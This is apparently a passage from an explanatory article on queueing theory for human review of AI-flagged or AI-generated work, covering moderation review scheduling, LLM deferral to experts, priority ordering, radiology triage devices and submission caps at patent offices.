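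In the benchmark, posts are reviewed without any wait, but there are only as many reviewing hours as on the real platform, and they must be used within a limited window of time. Suppose that all posts arrive in the morning and expire before reviewers start in the evening. The day has enough reviewers for every post, but none can be checked in time. A benchmark without windows would give this platform a perfect score, and every real policy would look bad in comparison. BACID's guarantee weakens as the window gets longer.

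The proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that a post does the same harm in every minute of its lifetime. It also assumes that the platform knows how harm varies within each type of post and how quickly reviewers handle that type. The first assumption is hard to accept given the evidence on hurried and tired reviewers, although BACID keeps the backlog short, which should reduce the pressure to hurry. The guarantee also leaves out constant factors, so a platform can't use it to predict its losses.

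### Learning from the posts that people check

A new platform doesn't know how harm varies within each type of post and has to learn this from reviews. Only reviewed posts provide that information, so the choice of what to review also determines what the classifier can learn.

A common approach in machine learning is to assume that uncertain options are good, which here means assuming that reviewing an unfamiliar type of post is valuable. Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but a video's lifetime is only 1/96 as long as a text post's. Text posts therefore build up a longer list, and because reviewers take the longest list first, they almost certainly never reach a video. The classifier then has no video reviews to learn from, so it keeps leaving the videos up.

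Their solution reserves one place in the queue for learning. If the classifier is too unsure whether a type of post is harmful on average, the platform puts one post of that type at the head of the queue. The queue never holds more than one of these learning posts at a time, so learning can't use up all of the reviewers' capacity.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a similar problem for a language model that answers questions and can refer them to experts. They find that the best rule refers a question if the model's chance of being right is below a threshold that depends on the time and the backlog. The threshold is:

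1 − (cost of one more referral/cost of a wrong answer)

The cost of a referral includes the delay it causes to others. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, an expert's review costs $5, and each waiting question costs $1 a minute. One question arrives each minute, and the experts have a 50% chance of finishing one in any minute. For the last question of the day, the paper's formulas give:

| Questions already waiting | Cost of one more referral | Refer if the model's chance of being right is below |
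|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 | 88% |
| 10 | $26 | 48% |
| 20 | $46 | 8% |

When 20 questions are waiting, the system should send out an answer unchecked even if it is probably wrong, because checking it would do almost as much harm as the error. The confidence an answer needs to skip review tends to be even lower earlier in the day, because a referral can also delay questions that haven't arrived yet.

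The system at first doesn't know how accurate the model is, and it learns only from the questions it refers. Saketos and colleagues therefore assume the lowest accuracy that fits the results so far, which leads to more referrals early on. Otherwise, a few lucky answers could make the model look reliable, and the system would stop referring the questions that might show it isn't. In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the backlog into account made no difference when the experts could answer each question before the next one arrived, but it reduced losses when they were slower. Saketos and colleagues, like Lykouris and Weng, assume the experts are always right.

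A rule that responds to the backlog can't make up for a permanent shortage of reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) proposes sending more cases to people when an AI system's reliability drifts, so that the queue absorbs some of the risk. But it finds that when arrivals and drift exceed a certain limit, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing without bound.

### Putting urgent items first

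Reordering a queue can shorten the wait for some items without changing what enters the queue. The refund clerk, who receives 10.8 claims an hour and averages five minutes per review, is busy 90% of the time, and claims wait 45 minutes on average. Suppose the shop marks a fifth of the claims as urgent, and the clerk takes those first but never interrupts a review for one.

Urgent claims take up 18% of the clerk's time (ρ₁). An urgent claim has to wait for the review in progress, which adds ρs, or 4.5 minutes, on average. It also waits for any urgent claims ahead of it. By Little's law, these take ρ₁W₁ minutes to review, so:

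W₁ = ρs + ρ₁W₁

W₁ = ρs/(1 − ρ₁)

This gives 4.5/0.82, or about 5.5 minutes. An ordinary claim waits for everything already on the list, and also for all the urgent claims that arrive in the meantime. Solving the same kind of equation gives:

W₂ = W₁/(1 − ρ)

Ordinary claims therefore wait ten times as long as urgent ones, about 55 minutes. The overall average is still 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 55 = 45 minutes. The clerk works at the same pace whatever the order, so the average backlog stays the same and, by Little's law, so does the average wait.

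The benefit shrinks quickly if the shop marks too many claims as urgent:

| Share marked urgent | Wait for urgent claims | Wait for ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 min | 47 min |
| 20% | 5.5 min | 55 min |
| 50% | 8.2 min | 82 min |
| 80% | 16 min | 161 min |

When 20% of claims are marked urgent, ordinary claims wait only ten minutes longer each, and urgent ones wait almost 40 minutes less. At 80%, the few remaining ordinary claims wait more than two and a half hours. If employees decide what is urgent, the share is likely to rise gradually, because marking a claim urgent has no downside for them.

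The average stays at 45 minutes only if urgent and ordinary claims take equally long to review. In the earlier mixture of one-minute and 21-minute claims, the average wait was 80 minutes when the clerk took the oldest first. Taking the short claims first would cut it to 26 minutes, and taking the long ones first would raise it to about four and a half hours. This is a problem for review gates because the urgent cases are often the difficult ones, which take longer. A standard rule is to divide the harm from a minute's delay by the review time and take the claim with the highest result first. By that rule, a 21-minute claim should go ahead of a one-minute claim only if each minute of delay does more than 21 times as much harm.

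A classifier that sets priorities will make mistakes, and a job it wrongly moves up delays the ones it overtakes. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), which uses content moderation as a motivating case, studies queues in which a model predicts each job's class. The paper derives a rule for ordering jobs that accounts for the delays caused by wrong predictions and comes close to the best possible order in a busy system.

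### AI triage in radiology

Hospitals already use AI to reorder queues for human review. A triage device examines scans as they arrive and moves those with signs of an urgent condition up the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the device changes only the order.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which clears these devices for sale, built a queueing model to estimate how much waiting time the devices save. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) compares the average wait per scan with and without a device. It varies the number of radiologists, how fast they read, how often scans arrive and how accurate the device is.

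The priority formulas show why these factors matter. Suppose 10% of scans show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and the device flags 90% of those along with 10% of the healthy scans. It then flags 18% of all scans, half of them by mistake. If each scan takes five minutes to read on average, the results are:

| Radiologists | Utilisation | Average wait without the device | Wait for patients with an embolism, with the device |
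|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 min | 3 min |
| 1 | 90% | 45 min | 10 min |
| 5 | 90% | 7.6 min | 1.7 min |

The same device saves patients 35 minutes when there is a single busy radiologist, but only two minutes if that radiologist is idle half the time, and about six with a busy team of five. It can't save patients more time than they would have waited without it, so it helps most where staff are short.

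The saving is also an average over patients the device flags and patients it misses. With one radiologist at 90% utilisation, a patient with an embolism waits about five minutes if the device flags the scan and 54 if it doesn't. The device misses one in ten of these patients, and they wait nine minutes longer than they would without it, because flagged scans, including false alarms, go ahead of theirs.

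*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) checked such predictions against a hospital's records for scans of patients with a possible embolism. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether triage speeds up the reports that matter. This study found that the time saved matched the model's predictions and varied with how the radiologists organised their work. The earlier studies may have disagreed because they took place in departments with different workloads and habits, even if the devices worked equally well. For instance, a device saves less time if staff already phone the radiologist about every patient who looks seriously ill.

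*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) also covers hospitals that use several devices for different diseases. As in the refund shop, each new kind of urgent case slightly reduces the benefit the others get from priority.

### A cap on review hours

Priority order and BACID both leave the manager to set reviewers' hours. *Flow-by-Flow* starts with those hours, using the fixed cap described earlier. An institution would choose the cap by comparing past workloads with error rates and staying below the workload at which errors start to rise.

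The proposal is for institutions where mistakes are serious and anyone may submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. It cites a surge at the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Each person can send a set number of ordinary submissions per period straight into the reviewers' queue. Submissions beyond that allowance, and any that are unusually demanding, must take an overflow path. The institution estimates how demanding a submission is without reading it. It counts features such as pages, patent claims and references, divides each count by the typical number in the submission's field, and multiplies together the results that are above one, with a weight for each feature. If every weight is one, an application with twice the typical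 number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2, or 8.

The overflow path has to impose a burden on each submission without using reviewers' time or judging content. *Flow-by-Flow* rules out fees, because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others. It gives the example of an in-person wait, in which the applicant shows identification at an office, stays for a set time and receives a code that admits one submission. If the base time is two hours and the threshold score is 2, the applicant whose application scored 8 would have to wait eight hours. AI can write 100,000 applications almost for free, but people would have to wait in person 100,000 times to submit them.

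The proposal uses this scheme only to show that such a path is possible, and doesn't recommend it as it stands. The wait would deter submissions of little value. If an hour of the applicant's time costs $30, four hours of waiting cost $120, which is more than many speculative applications are worth. The wait would hardly affect valuable submissions, and a large company could pay people to wait. Waiting would be hardest for people with disabilities, low incomes or a long journey to the office.

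A simulation compared the full design with hiring and training alone, using 100,000 combinations of assumed growth rates. The design postponed when demand exceeds capacity in 91% of the combinations, by a median of three years. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the design did better in fewer than half. A limit on submissions per person was more dependable because it slows the growth of demand. Nobody has tried the design, so these results all depend on the assumed ranges.

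### Refusing, deferring or passing the excess

Any limit on what enters a queue raises the question of what happens to the rest. Suppose the refund shop again receives 14 claims an hour that are over its limit, and wants to keep its clerk at 90% utilisation. The clerk can take 10.8 of them, which leaves about 26 a day. If 5% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong and the clerk catches 80% of the errors, the shop has these options:

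| What the shop does with the excess | Result | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the refunds | About 24 customers a day lose a refund they should have had | Customers |
| Defers the claims to a second list | The second list grows by about 26 claims a day | Customers on that list |
| Passes the claims without review | About one more wrong refund a day goes out | The shop |

Passing looks best here, because one wrong refund probably does less harm than 24 angry customers. Passing would do even less harm if the shop chose the claims where a check would help least, as BACID does, instead of picking them at random. If most of the agent's proposals were wrong, refusing would be better.

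Deferring makes sense if the excess is temporary. After a five-day week, the second list would hold 128 claims. If arrivals then fell to 8 an hour, the clerk could also clear 2.8 deferred claims an hour and finish the list in about six working days. If arrivals stayed at 14 an hour, the list would keep growing, and the shop would eventually have to refuse or pass some claims anyway.

The shop's choice is easier than most because it bears the consequences of the errors it lets through. When a platform passes a harmful post, the people who see it bear most of the harm, and when a patent office passes a weak application, competitors may have to work around an invalid patent. Such organisations may pass too much, particularly because they can see a long queue but often can't see the errors they miss. By contrast, the software company whose reviewers approved more code without comment could expect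 to deal with the consequences itself.

*Flow-by-Flow* rejects passing for this reason. It also keeps everyone's right to submit, so most of the excess has to wait. If that wait became unreasonable, the institution could set quotas or hold lotteries.

### Whether a cap only moves the wait

One could object that a cap makes the queue look shorter by keeping people outside it. At the refund shop, admitted claims would wait an average of 45 minutes, but that figure excludes everyone on the second list.

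*Flow-by-Flow* accepts much of this and states that the cap limits reviewers' hours but doesn't by itself limit the backlog. In its simulation, half of demand would typically be above capacity after ten years even with the full design, compared with 82% with hiring and training alone. After 20 years, both shares would be above 90%.

Its reply is that an overloaded institution rations review whether or not it admits doing so. Without a cap, reviewers barely read submissions, so applicants get quick decisions without a real examination. An explicit limit lets people see who is waiting and challenge the rules. The right to submit doesn't include a right to an immediate answer, and applicants would keep their original filing date, which often decides who owns an invention. Urgent court orders and cases with legal deadlines would have a separate queue.

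Keeping the filing date protects an inventor from losing a patent to a later applicant, but it doesn't help a company that needs the patent to raise money this year. Delay can also break the law, since international rules require patent offices to decide within a reasonable time. According to the proposal, some countries would have to change their laws. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting the number of claims per application, but withdrew it two years later after a court challenge.

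The reply is strongest where the difficulty of entering the queue makes people drop submissions they didn't much value, because total demand then falls. At the refund shop, a customer who is owed money is unlikely to give up so easily, so a cap would mostly move the wait to before the claim reaches the clerk's list. A cap could still be worthwhile if it stopped the clerk from rushing, but the manager should measure the wait from when the customer complains, not from when the claim reaches the list.
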